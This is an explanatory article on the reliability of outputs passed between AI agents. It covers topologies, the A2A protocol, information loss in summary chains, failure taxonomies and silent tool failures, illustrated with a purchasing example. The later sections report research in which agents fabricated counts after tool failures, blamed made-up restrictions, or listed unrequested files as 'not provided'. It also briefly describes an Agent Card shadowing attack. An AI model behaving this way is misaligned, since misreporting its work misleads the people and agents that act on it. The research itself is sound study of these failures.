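# Reliability of outputs passed between communicating AI agents

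## Agents, messages and what reliability means

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They write software, search the web, answer customers and place orders, and they increasingly hand parts of a job to one another. For example, one agent looks something up and a second acts on the answer. The second agent usually cannot observe how the first does its work. If another company runs the first agent, the second may have no way to learn which model or database produced the answer. The reliability of messages between agents concerns how often such answers are right, how they come to be wrong, and what happens when a group of agents bases its decisions on them.

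*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A *tool* is anything outside the model that the agent calls for information or action, such as a search engine, a database or a code runner. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), formalizes the loop. The agent holds a history h, which at first contains only the task. A decision function π, in practice the language model, picks an action a = π(h), usually a tool call with particular settings. The environment returns an observation o, the software appends the pair (a, o) to h, and the model picks its next action from the longer history.

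The model's *context* is the text it works from at any moment. A *message* is any output of one agent that enters another agent's context, including reports, files and shared notes as well as direct replies. Instructions, tool results and messages from other agents all enter the same context, mostly as text. Unless the surrounding software labels them, the model must rely mostly on wording to tell a measured number from another agent's guess.

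### A purchasing team

Suppose three agents handle a manufacturer's routine purchases. The *order reader* takes a purchase request and extracts what the factory wants: 400 bearings of a certain type, on site by Friday. The *stock agent*, which belongs to a supplier, takes a part number, queries the supplier's stock database (its tool) and replies with a quantity. The third agent, an *orchestrator*, assigns work to other agents, combines their results and decides whether to buy. Buying saves the manufacturer £300 against its usual source if the bearings exist, but leads to a late rush order that costs £1,200 if they don't.

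The figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a very similar one, in which a shop's inventory agent reads the stock databases and its order agent contacts outside suppliers' agents when something runs low.

Even a team this small can fail in several ways. The order reader may misread 400 as 40. The stock agent may look up the wrong part, or its database may be out of date. The orchestrator may draw the wrong conclusion from two correct reports.

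### Who receives messages from whom

Reid and colleagues call any set of agents a multi-agent system if the agents can affect what the others do or know. The system's *topology* is the pattern of which agents receive messages from which others. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a directed graph, with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output enters the second agent's context.

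In the simplest topology, several agents work alone and report to an aggregator, which may be another agent or a program that counts votes. Messages go only to the aggregator, so no worker receives another's output. In a *star*, messages run both to and from a central agent, so a claim can travel from one outer agent to another through the hub. The purchasing team is a small star. The stock agent can look up the part only because the orchestrator passed on what the order reader had extracted.

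In a *chain*, which has no hub, each agent works on the output of the one before it. For example, a research agent may feed a writing agent, which feeds an editing agent. The editing agent then sees the research agent's findings only as the writing agent presented them. In a *mesh*, every agent receives messages from every other, as in a round-table debate. With five agents, including the aggregator or hub if there is one, there are four arrows when the agents report separately, four in a chain, eight in a star and twenty in a mesh.

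Names for these patterns vary. Kim and colleagues call separate reporting "independent", the star "centralized" and the mesh "decentralized", and they add a hybrid in which agents under an orchestrator also talk to each other. Real systems often mix the patterns. Who sends messages to whom determines which agents a wrong claim can reach.

### Remote agents and the Agent2Agent protocol

The manufacturer runs the order reader and can read its instructions, log its tool calls and swap its model. The manufacturer can't do any of this with the stock agent. The stock agent is a *remote agent*, meaning that another agent consults it through an interface, without access to its model, tools, data or reasoning.

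Agents from different companies need a common format for such contacts, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now support it. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two roles. The *client* sends a request on behalf of a user or another system, and the *server*, also called the "remote agent", processes it and responds. When the orchestrator asks the stock agent about bearings, the orchestrator is the client and the stock agent is the server.

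The A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes the remote agent as "opaque" from the client's side. This opacity is deliberate. It lets a supplier offer a service without exposing its warehouse software, and it lets two companies connect their agents without agreeing on how to build them. The drawback is that the client cannot inspect how the remote agent works.

Before work starts, the client can read the remote agent's *Agent Card*, a file in which the provider lists the agent's name, version, description, network addresses, accepted data formats, required credentials and skills. Each skill consists mainly of a name, a description and tags, often with example requests. The specification describes skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at", but it defines no field for the likelihood of success.

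After the client sends a request, it typically receives a *task* with an identifier and a state (such as working, failed or completed), and then one or more *artifacts*, which hold the output. A2A uses "Message" only for the conversational turns around a task, but an artifact that the client's model reads is also a message in the broader sense defined above.

In a sample exchange from the A2A Project, a client asks about today's weather and receives a task in the completed state, with a one-line artifact that forecasts sun and a high of 75°F. The response doesn't include which weather service supplied the forecast, how old it is, or how often this agent's forecasts are correct. The remote agent itself reports the task as completed, and it can do so even when the forecast is wrong.

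The card, the task and the artifact have no standard field for the model, the tools, the age of the data or a measured accuracy. Providers can add more information through free-form metadata or an extension. One example in the specification adds citations to an artifact, with a title, a web address and an access date for each source. That would be a start on *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and which agents and tools it passed through. But the provider decides whether to offer such an extension, and its agent fills in the entries, so a client that doesn't check the cited sources is still trusting the remote agent.

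### When a message is reliable

A message is *reliable* for a receiver when the receiver can act on it and be right at a known rate. Suppose the orchestrator has records of 200 occasions when the stock agent reported enough stock, and the goods turned up on 184 of them, or 92%. Buying then brings an average gain of 0.92 × £300 − 0.08 × £1,200 = £180 per order, so the orchestrator should buy. At a rate of 75%, buying would lose an average of £75 per order, and the break-even rate is 80%.

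A message can be useful even if the sender's rate is not high. A receiver that knows the rate is 75% can decline to buy or ask a second supplier, and it will do better than one that buys on trust. A receiver that has the rate wrong is worse off, and an average can easily mislead it, because a rate is always specific to a kind of question as well as to a sender. Suppose 160 of the 200 reports concerned common parts and the agent was right about 156 of them (97.5%), while the other 40 concerned specialist parts and it was right about 28 (70%). An orchestrator that applies the overall rate of 92% to a specialist part will buy when it should not.

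Reid and colleagues use "reliability" for an agent's ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials, and contrast it with capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions. Reliability in this sense is a property of the sender alone, but whether an agent is a reliable source also depends somewhat on the receiver. The same stock agent can be a reliable source for a buyer with 200 orders on file, while a buyer who has never dealt with the supplier does not know how reliable it is, and nothing on the Agent Card makes up for that missing history.

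Reliability and honesty are different properties. An honest sender does not try to mislead, but it can still be wrong, for example when a stock agent reads a stale database. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) emphasise unreliability over deception because they judged that most of the risk to organisations at that time came from agents with too little ability rather than from skilled manipulators. A dishonest sender can also be reliable. If a supplier's agent overstates every quantity by exactly a tenth, a buyer who knows this can read 440 as 400 and order with confidence.

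Authenticity concerns who sent something and whether anyone altered it on the way. A2A lets a provider sign its Agent Card. The provider's software puts the card into a canonical form, so that the same content always yields the same string of characters, and then uses a private key to compute a signature from that string. The client puts the card into the same form and checks the signature against the matching public key. This guards against a known attack called *shadowing*, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which requests go. As Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, the client must still decide whether it wants to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The signature also covers only the card, which does not include the stock count. Even if the supplier signed every answer, a signature under "500 in stock" would prove that the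 supplier sent those words, but the count could still be wrong.

Reid and colleagues (2026) define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. In A2A, the server checks who the client is and applies its own policies on what that client may do. An agent that needs a further permission partway through a task can pause until the client or another party supplies it. In the purchasing team, the supplier may have given the stock agent full rights to read the warehouse database, and the manufacturer may have given the orchestrator a spending limit of £10,000, but neither permission makes the stock agent better at finding the right row in the database.

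### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

Xie and colleagues sort wrong claims by what they conflict with. A *factuality error* contradicts the reference the evaluator uses to judge the task, such as the correct answers in a dataset or another external standard the evaluator has named in advance. A *faithfulness error* is a claim that the agent's own evidence contradicts or fails to support. This evidence is anything in the agent's context, including instructions, messages from other agents, tool results and documents. A claim can be a faithfulness error only if the agent has such evidence and either the task requires the agent to stick to it or the agent cites it as the basis for the claim. A claim can be both kinds of error at once.

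Suppose instead that the stock agent accurately reports an outdated database entry. The entry lists 500 bearings, but other customers have taken most of them since the last update, and 120 are left. The agent replies that 500 are in stock. Its answer is faithful because it matches the evidence, but it is also a factuality error because the supplier cannot ship 400 bearings by Friday. The second row below shows this case, and the other rows show variations of it.

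| Database entry | On the shelf | Agent's report | Faithful to the database? | Right about the shelf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | yes | yes |
| 500 | 120 | 500 | yes | no |
| 500 | 120 | 120 | no | yes, by luck |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | no | no |

The verdict on the second row depends on the reference, and Xie and colleagues allow "verified tool outputs" to serve as one. An evaluator who uses the database as the reference will mark 500 as correct, so the score will not show the error, even though the factory still won't get its bearings. A database that nobody has compared with the shelf is evidence, but it is not yet "verified" and should not serve as the reference. For a purchase, the sensible reference is what the supplier can deliver.

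Wording can also change whether a message is faithful or true. Suppose the database entry is timestamped 6 a.m. on Monday. "The database listed 500 on Monday at six" is both faithful and true. "There are 500 in stock now" is a factual error, and on a strict reading it is also a faithfulness error, because a two-day-old entry doesn't support a claim about current stock.

Whether an output is faithful also depends on which agent's evidence it is compared with. The orchestrator never sees the database, only the stock agent's message. If it tells the factory that 500 bearings are available, it is faithful to that message but wrong about how many are on the shelf. The orchestrator can check its own summary against the message, but it can't check the message against the database, let alone the database against the warehouse.

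A wrong message does its damage when the receiver builds on it. Xie and colleagues call this *adoption*. The false claim becomes a commitment or a premise of the receiver's own output, either because the output logically entails the claim or because its conclusion would not hold without it. An orchestrator that places the order on the basis of the supplier's figure of 500 has adopted that figure, even if it never mentions it. If the orchestrator instead repeats the figure, objects that the entry is two days old and asks again, it has not adopted it.

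## Information lost between sender and receiver

A true message can still mislead its receiver by omitting a relevant fact. Suppose the supplier's database correctly lists 500 bearings on the shelf, and the stock agent reports 500 in stock. If another customer has reserved 300 of them, the supplier can ship only 200 by Friday, too few to fill the manufacturer's order for 400. The agent's report contains no factuality or faithfulness error, but it omits the reservation, which would have changed the decision.

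*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) sets out three requirements for a good decision when the evidence is spread across several agents. *Sufficiency* means that the message format can carry what the decision needs. It fails if the stock agent's reply has room only for a quantity. *Selection* means that the sender picks out the relevant facts and sends them. It fails if the stock agent could have mentioned the reservation and didn't. *Utilisation* means that the receiver draws the right conclusion from what arrives. It fails if the orchestrator reads about the reservation and orders 400 anyway.

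### When a probability is not enough

An agent can pass on its evidence or only a conclusion with a probability attached. The shorter message, with only the conclusion and probability, can be worthless even when the probability is perfectly accurate, although it seems to be exactly what a decision-maker wants.

In Chu and Shen's example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Whichever type the customer ordered, the delivered connector is equally likely to be A or B, so the first agent reports a 50% chance of a match. The second agent is in the same position and also reports 50%. A receiver with both reports learns nothing about whether the connectors match, while "ordered A" and "delivered B" would have settled the question.

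Chu and Shen measure this kind of damage with *logarithmic loss*, a penalty of −ln p for a forecast that gave probability p to what then happened. A forecast of 50% costs 0.693 whichever way things turn out, and a forecast of 100% costs nothing if it is right. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The *reporting loss* is then

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

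Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, U is their private evidence, and P is the list of probabilities the agents would report if they reasoned perfectly. The first H is the lowest average loss a receiver could achieve from the probabilities, and the second is the lowest it could achieve from the evidence. Their difference equals the mutual information I, which is how much a receiver who already has every probability would still learn about the outcome by seeing the evidence. For the connectors the difference is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 nats, so the probabilities preserve none of the private evidence's information about the outcome. A better sending model cannot reduce this difference, because the formula already assumes perfect reports.

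Agents can sometimes combine what they know by sharing only their probabilities. The standard case is *conditional independence*, where the agents' observations are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. Suppose a machine has an even chance of a fault, and a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates one. The odds of a fault are now 3 to 1. Three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors indicate a fault. An agent's own reading multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects for this and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, the same figure that someone with all the readings would reach. A plain average of the reports would stay at 87.5%.

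In experiments with two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, this corrected formula recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings in the machine task. It did much worse on a fuller version of the connector task, in which the order and the product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, with two possible values for each. The connectors had to match, and the product's capacity and temperature rating had to meet the order's requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases. When a program instead forwarded the specifications to a model acting as the final reader, the model was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly correct probabilities, so the gap came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

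Even 44 correct out of 60 (73%) overstates how useful the probabilities are to the receiver. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible, so a receiver that always answered "incompatible" would be right on 46 of the 64 (72%).

Chu and Shen also built a task in which they could set the reporting loss in advance. Across nine settings, the larger Qwen model's extra loss from combining probabilities was within 0.020 nats of the formula's prediction. The smaller model's loss was further from the prediction because the formula covers only the loss caused by the format, and this model also made errors in estimating some of its own probabilities and in interpreting some of the full evidence.

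### Knowing what to send

A sender can leave out the relevant fact even when the message format has room for it, and often it can't identify that fact until it receives the question. In a lookup task, one agent had a manual that listed whether a machine needed service for each of 16 or 64 error codes. Another agent had the code the machine was showing. If the agent with the manual sends the first message, it has to cover every possible code, so the number of bits it needs grows in proportion to the number of entries. If the other agent first sends the code, a manual with 64 entries requires only 6 bits for the question and 1 bit for the answer.

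Chu and Shen limited the messages to 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A simple program sent manual entries in order until it reached the limit. The message included the needed entry in 29 of 100 cases, and the final reader, guessing when necessary, answered 74 correctly. When the manual holder received the code first, both Qwen models scored 100 out of 100. Both methods also scored 100 when everyone knew the code from the start, so the gain came from telling the manual holder what to look up. Models that chose which entries to send without knowing the code scored 66 and 69, partly because they sent fewer entries than the limit allowed.

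Asking first lost its advantage when a compressed table of up to 64 entries fitted within the 64 tokens. It also took three model calls instead of one, and for the larger Qwen model it used about 12,200 tokens of total computation per case, compared with 4,700.

Asking first works only if the agents actually ask. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right when it was supposed to ask first, slightly fewer than the 37 it got right with the fixed program. The answer was correct in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry reached the final reader.

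Much stronger models also fail to ask. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs of agents that used models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and worked for different people or organisations, each with private files. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to prepare a document with the help of two to four specialists, and the researchers varied whether the task description named the specialist who held a missing file. The lead agent usually wrote to that specialist if the description named them, but otherwise it often contacted nobody, although it could look up the other agents in a directory. One agent in an antitrust case listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not provided" when agents it had never contacted held both.

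Writing "not provided" in a finished document is worse than leaving the item out, because it suggests to the reader that someone looked. A purchasing team of AI agents can run into the same problem. If the orchestrator asks only "Do you have this bearing?", the stock agent has to guess whether reservations, delivery dates or minimum orders matter. If it asks "Can you deliver 400 to this address by Friday?", the stock agent has a reason to check all of them.

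### Facts that arrive and go unused

To test utilisation, Chu and Shen enlarged the manual to 1,024 entries and sent all of it, in compressed form, together with the code, so nothing was missing. The larger Qwen model still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly when limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens. With identical prompts and a limit of 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the second run rules out the message as their cause. Whether a message is good enough therefore depends partly on how much reasoning the receiver can use to interpret it, which the sender usually cannot know.

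Experiments with Silo-Bench, a set of 30 algorithmic problems whose data is split among several agents, gave a similar result on a larger scale. According to Meiklejohn's summary of the 1,620 experiments in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the agents set up sensible lines of communication and exchanged the right information, but failed to combine it into a correct answer.

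Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final document before the agents they had asked for information could reply, and did so more often in larger teams. They also describe facts that one agent stated in a message but neither agent entered in the matching field of its records. A later agent that reads only the records will miss these facts, even though the conversation log contains them.

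Chu and Shen's numbers come from synthetic tasks with yes-or-no answers and rigidly structured messages, and from small open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The reporting loss is a mathematical limit and applies to any model. The rates at which agents failed to ask or misread a table are specific to these models and probably lower in the strongest current ones. The method of diagnosis, which is to rerun the final agent with all the evidence after a team gets something wrong, may carry over best. If the agent still fails, the problem is in utilisation, and if it now succeeds, information was lost before reaching it.

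### Summaries of summaries

In a chain, each agent receives only what the previous agent wrote. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Lost Before Translation* with a version of the telephone game. They took a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They gave the article to an agent running on Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next agent, which got the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times.

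After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the 26 pieces of information survived. Most of the loss came within the first 20 steps, by which point the text was close to its final state. If each step had lost a constant share, about 21 pieces would have remained at step 20. Real chains are rarely 100 agents long, so the early losses are the ones that matter in practice.

The place name survived in every chain. The vote count survived in 30% of them, while percentages, quotations and hedges, including the article's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", mostly disappeared within one to three steps. A reader at the end of the chain learns that Riverside will renovate its libraries but probably not that a councilman expected the money to run out. The wording also drifted toward the same moderate level of confidence, whether the original was tentative or emphatic.

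Some of this loss was to be expected, since an agent told to pass on the important parts is supposed to drop the rest. But developers give agents much the same instruction whenever they ask for a summary, and each agent had to judge what was important without knowing what the last reader would need. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a final agent to write the message up for a human, it restored almost none of the lost information.

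Repeated rewording can alter facts as well as drop them. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the lorry had become a bus by the tenth round and the fine was in dollars. In the hundredth version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. Each version reads smoothly, so a receiver couldn't tell from the last one that the facts had changed.

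When Llama 3.1 translated news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower randomness and stricter instructions slowed the decline. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the rate of decline is weak evidence about current systems.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a harder kind of handover, where the agents had to work out for themselves what was worth passing on. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and scored each attempt from 0 to 5. Every model averaged at least 4.6 when given the designer's statement of the rules, which never exceeds 300 characters, so a note of that length can hold everything a player needs. In the main experiment, eight agents played one attempt each, and each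 left a 300-character note for the next. Liu compared them with a single agent that played all eight attempts and remembered everything.

All six models did worse in the chain, which typically ended at the level the single agent reached after about four attempts. To find out why, Liu tested two more arrangements. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol in attempts five to eight, on the ten games where it lost most.

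| Arrangement | What the next player receives | What the note-writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | its own full memory | no note | 4.24 |
| New agents, full record | every earlier screen and action | no note | 4.29 |
| Notes from the record | a 300-character note | every earlier screen and action | 3.47 |
| Notes from notes | a 300-character note | the last note and one attempt | 1.65 |

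The chain of notes scored 2.59 points below the single agent. New agents with the full record scored slightly higher than the single agent (4.29 against 4.24), so changing the agent did not cause the loss. Condensing the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total. These are the games with the largest losses, so the gap is smaller in general. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points, and access to the record recovered 0.39 of them.

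When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Liu attributes this to rules that become visible only when a player compares several attempts. One agent sees a lamp blink before the game ends but leaves it out of the note because it doesn't know that the blink matters. A later agent sees another piece of the pattern and has nothing to compare it with. Better instructions, such as asking for evidence or a list of open questions, made little difference. Longer notes did help. At 1,500 characters, the score rose from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the notes had room for observations that nobody yet understood.

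The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size occur in real work. The practical advice still seems sound. If a system keeps a running summary, it should also keep the original record and write each new summary from that record.

Estimates from real use are rougher. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) analysed 600 logs of research agents and found that when a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned it 57% of the time. The paper treats this as the share of findings that survives one layer of summarising, so two layers would keep about a third. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an agent loses nothing by ignoring a useless result. Still, each added layer can drop more information, and later layers can't recover it without going back to the source.

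### How often failures lie between agents

Controlled tasks show how information gets lost, but not what share of failures in working systems this loss causes. The usual source on causes of failure in such systems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators helped to study execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The study derived 14 kinds of failure from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list. A language model then applied these labels to a larger collection, which now holds more than 1,600 traces. Its labels were 94% accurate when checked against those of the human experts.

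The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. System design problems, such as an agent repeating finished steps or not noticing that it should stop, account for 44.2% of the recorded failures. Missing or faulty verification accounts for 23.5%. The remaining 32.4% are what Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment, which breaks down as follows.

| Failure between agents | Share of all recorded failures |
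|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| The conversation starts over | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |

The category's name is partly misleading, because its largest item occurs within a single agent, which reasons its way to one action and then takes another. The three items that correspond most closely to selection and utilisation are failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information, and they add up to just under 10%. The figure for withholding is likely too low, because someone reading a log can spot a withheld fact only if the log shows that the agent had it. Shekkizhar and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of failure looked at agents that shared a workspace or worked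 for a single owner, where there is less to withhold than between a manufacturer and a supplier.

A trace can contain several failures, so counting traces gives different figures from counting failures. In the same data, Rong He found at least one inter-agent failure in 53.3% of traces and some kind of failure in 75.3%. From the number of handoffs in each trace, Rong He estimates that about one brief in sixteen leads to work that misses what the sender wanted. At that rate, a run with 14 handoffs, the median for the framework ChatDev, has a 59% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.939¹⁴). In the labeled data, 62% of ChatDev's runs have inter-agent failures. The estimate comes mainly from one other framework, Magentic, because the number of handoffs hardly varies in most of the rest.

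All of these shares describe old models. The newest are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2024 and early 2025). Some recent papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still cite an earlier count (41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%) based on only about 200 traces.

The shares also depend heavily on how the agents work together. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 labels to failed runs of newer agents that could consult a stronger model. The two most common failures in those runs were ignoring the other agent's input and incorrect verification. Ignoring input was frequent on programming tasks and much rarer on a second benchmark, τ²-bench.

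An error identified in a failed run may not have caused the failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared failed debates among open-weight models with 500 that had ended in the right answer. They found at least one error in 91% of the successful debates, and mistakes in reasoning or in the use of evidence were about as common in these as in the failed ones. The two groups differed mainly in whether the agents corrected errors. Agents failed to correct an error in 94% of the failed debates, compared with 37% of the successful ones.

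## Remote agents and the tools they depend on

A message can arrive complete and still be wrong if the sender took its facts from a bad source. To answer a question about bearings correctly, the stock agent has to pick the right part, form the right query, get a correct count from the database and report it accurately. Suppose these steps succeed 99%, 98%, 95% and 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all four succeed 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 92% of the time, which matches the rate in the orchestrator's records. Even if the model made no mistakes, the rate would rise only to 95%, because the database would still return a wrong count one time in twenty.

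The orchestrator has the overall rate but none of the four factors. Suppose the supplier moves to a new warehouse system whose database is right only 80% of the time. The overall rate drops to 77%, below the 80% at which buying breaks even. Because the Agent Card, the model and the wording of the replies haven't changed, the orchestrator still assumes a rate of 92% and can detect the drop only from late deliveries.

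### Loud and silent failures

A *loud failure* comes with a sign that something went wrong, such as an error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, defines a *silent failure* as one where the call appears to succeed, the returned information isn't good enough for the task, and nobody adequately discloses this to the user or agent further along. For example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and the agent presents them as "the records".

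A remote agent can detect a failure that its client can't. If the database returns an error, the stock agent can see it. But if the stock agent replies "500 in stock" anyway, the orchestrator can't tell that the lookup failed. The table shows how each kind of failure appears to the remote agent and to its client.

| What goes wrong | What the stock agent gets | A reply that discloses it | A reply that hides it |
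|---|---|---|---|
| The database is down | an error or a timeout | "I couldn't reach the database" | "500 in stock" |
| The database returns nothing | success, with an empty result | "The lookup found no record" | "None in stock" |
| The data is stale or wrong | a normal-looking count | "500 as of Monday, 6 a.m." | "500 in stock" |
| The query has a wrong argument | a count for something else | "2,300 across all warehouses" | "2,300 in stock" |
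| The agent never queries the database | nothing | "I haven't checked" | "500 in stock" |

The failure is obvious to the stock agent only in the first row. In the third and fourth rows, the agent may not know that anything is wrong, so it can send the reply in the last column even if it is honest.

### What happens in each case

When the database is down, the stock agent will usually report it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, 688 lookup questions about things like the stock level of a part. Every tool call returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest, regardless of intent, if it stated a value that the tool result couldn't support or blamed a made-up policy or restriction for the missing answer. None of the 172 responses after a timeout or a server error was dishonest.

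Results are less reassuring for longer tasks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. Each task had another route to the answer. After a timeout, the agents found the right answer in 60% of runs, reported failure or gave no result in 25%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15%. Results may be worse than on shorter tasks because an agent looking for a way around a fault has more chances to settle for the wrong data.

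An empty result can mean that the supplier doesn't stock the part, that the agent mistyped the number, or that a table failed to load. Sethi and colleagues found 8% of responses dishonest after an empty result, and 45% when the tool returned the placeholder "[REDACTED]" instead of the value. The 45% probably overstates the danger to a receiver, because it includes answers that just repeat the placeholder, which an orchestrator would notice. If the agent reads an empty result as "none in stock", the manufacturer loses a £300 saving, but if the agent makes up a count of 500, the manufacturer may pay £1,200 for a rush order.

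Stale, incomplete or wrong data can look just like good data. Of the nine faults that Kaynar and colleagues injected, partial results led to false answers most often, in 38% of runs. One agent received half of a table, added it up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The rate would probably have been higher if the fault had not left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. By contrast, when the system denied the agent access to a file, 78% of runs ended in an honest failure.

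To check that the content of the result caused the false answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned. Misleading partial data led to false answers in 35% of runs, while an explicit refusal led to them in 16%. A purchasing team could run into this problem if the supplier's list of reservations came back cut short. The stock agent would subtract too little from the count on the shelf and promise bearings already reserved for someone else. A second agent that used the same list would make the same mistake, so its agreement would be little evidence that the first was right.

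A wrong argument does little harm if the tool rejects it, but many tools don't. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The worst of these counts was 691 times too large. Three APIs silently dropped a filter whose value had a typo. Of the 14 that could be tested for missing records, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

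Suppose the stock agent queries a database for bearings where "warehouse" is Leeds, but the field is named "site" in the database. If the database ignores the unknown filter, it returns the count for the whole country. The orchestrator then reads "2,300 in stock" and can't tell that most of them are days away.

The client of a remote agent never sees the API documentation the agent uses, either. Dip and colleagues also gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name and had them query nine real APIs. Agents running on seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 90% of runs. With the correct documentation, they were right in 92% of runs. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better with the faulty documentation, but still reported a wrong count in 58% of runs.

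Evidence is thinnest for agents that never call their tool and invent the result. Sethi and colleagues forced the first call, so their rates exclude this case. The closest observation is in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026). One of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote a tool call into the text of its reply instead of sending it in the format that the software executes, so the call never ran. This happened in an average of 1.8 turns per trial. Kraishan treats it as a quirk of that model in that interface and doesn't report how often an invented result followed. Still, a stock agent whose call never ran could report an invented count.

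### Noticing a fault and reporting it

A remote agent can warn its client only about faults that it notices. Kraishan ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 trials, and injected one fault at a chosen point in most of them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Even the 59% overstates how well they detected errors, because they also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the call had worked. In Kraishan's tasks, agents could sometimes recognize a wrong value by comparing it with an earlier step. A stock agent that receives a single count has much less to compare it with, so it would probably notice fewer errors.

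Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for cases where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without noticing the fault, and builds its answer on that data. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. When a call visibly failed and the agent retried it repeatedly, the agent usually gave up and said so. Only 7% of runs with three or more such retries ended in a false answer.

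The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, the share of false answers rose from 17% to 26%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with related models that answer without a separate thinking phase, and the reasoning models flagged faults 9 percentage points less often. Part of the explanation may be that Kraishan judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote after the tool result. A model that spotted the problem in its private reasoning but didn't mention it would count as having missed it, and the outcome for the client would be the same as if it had.

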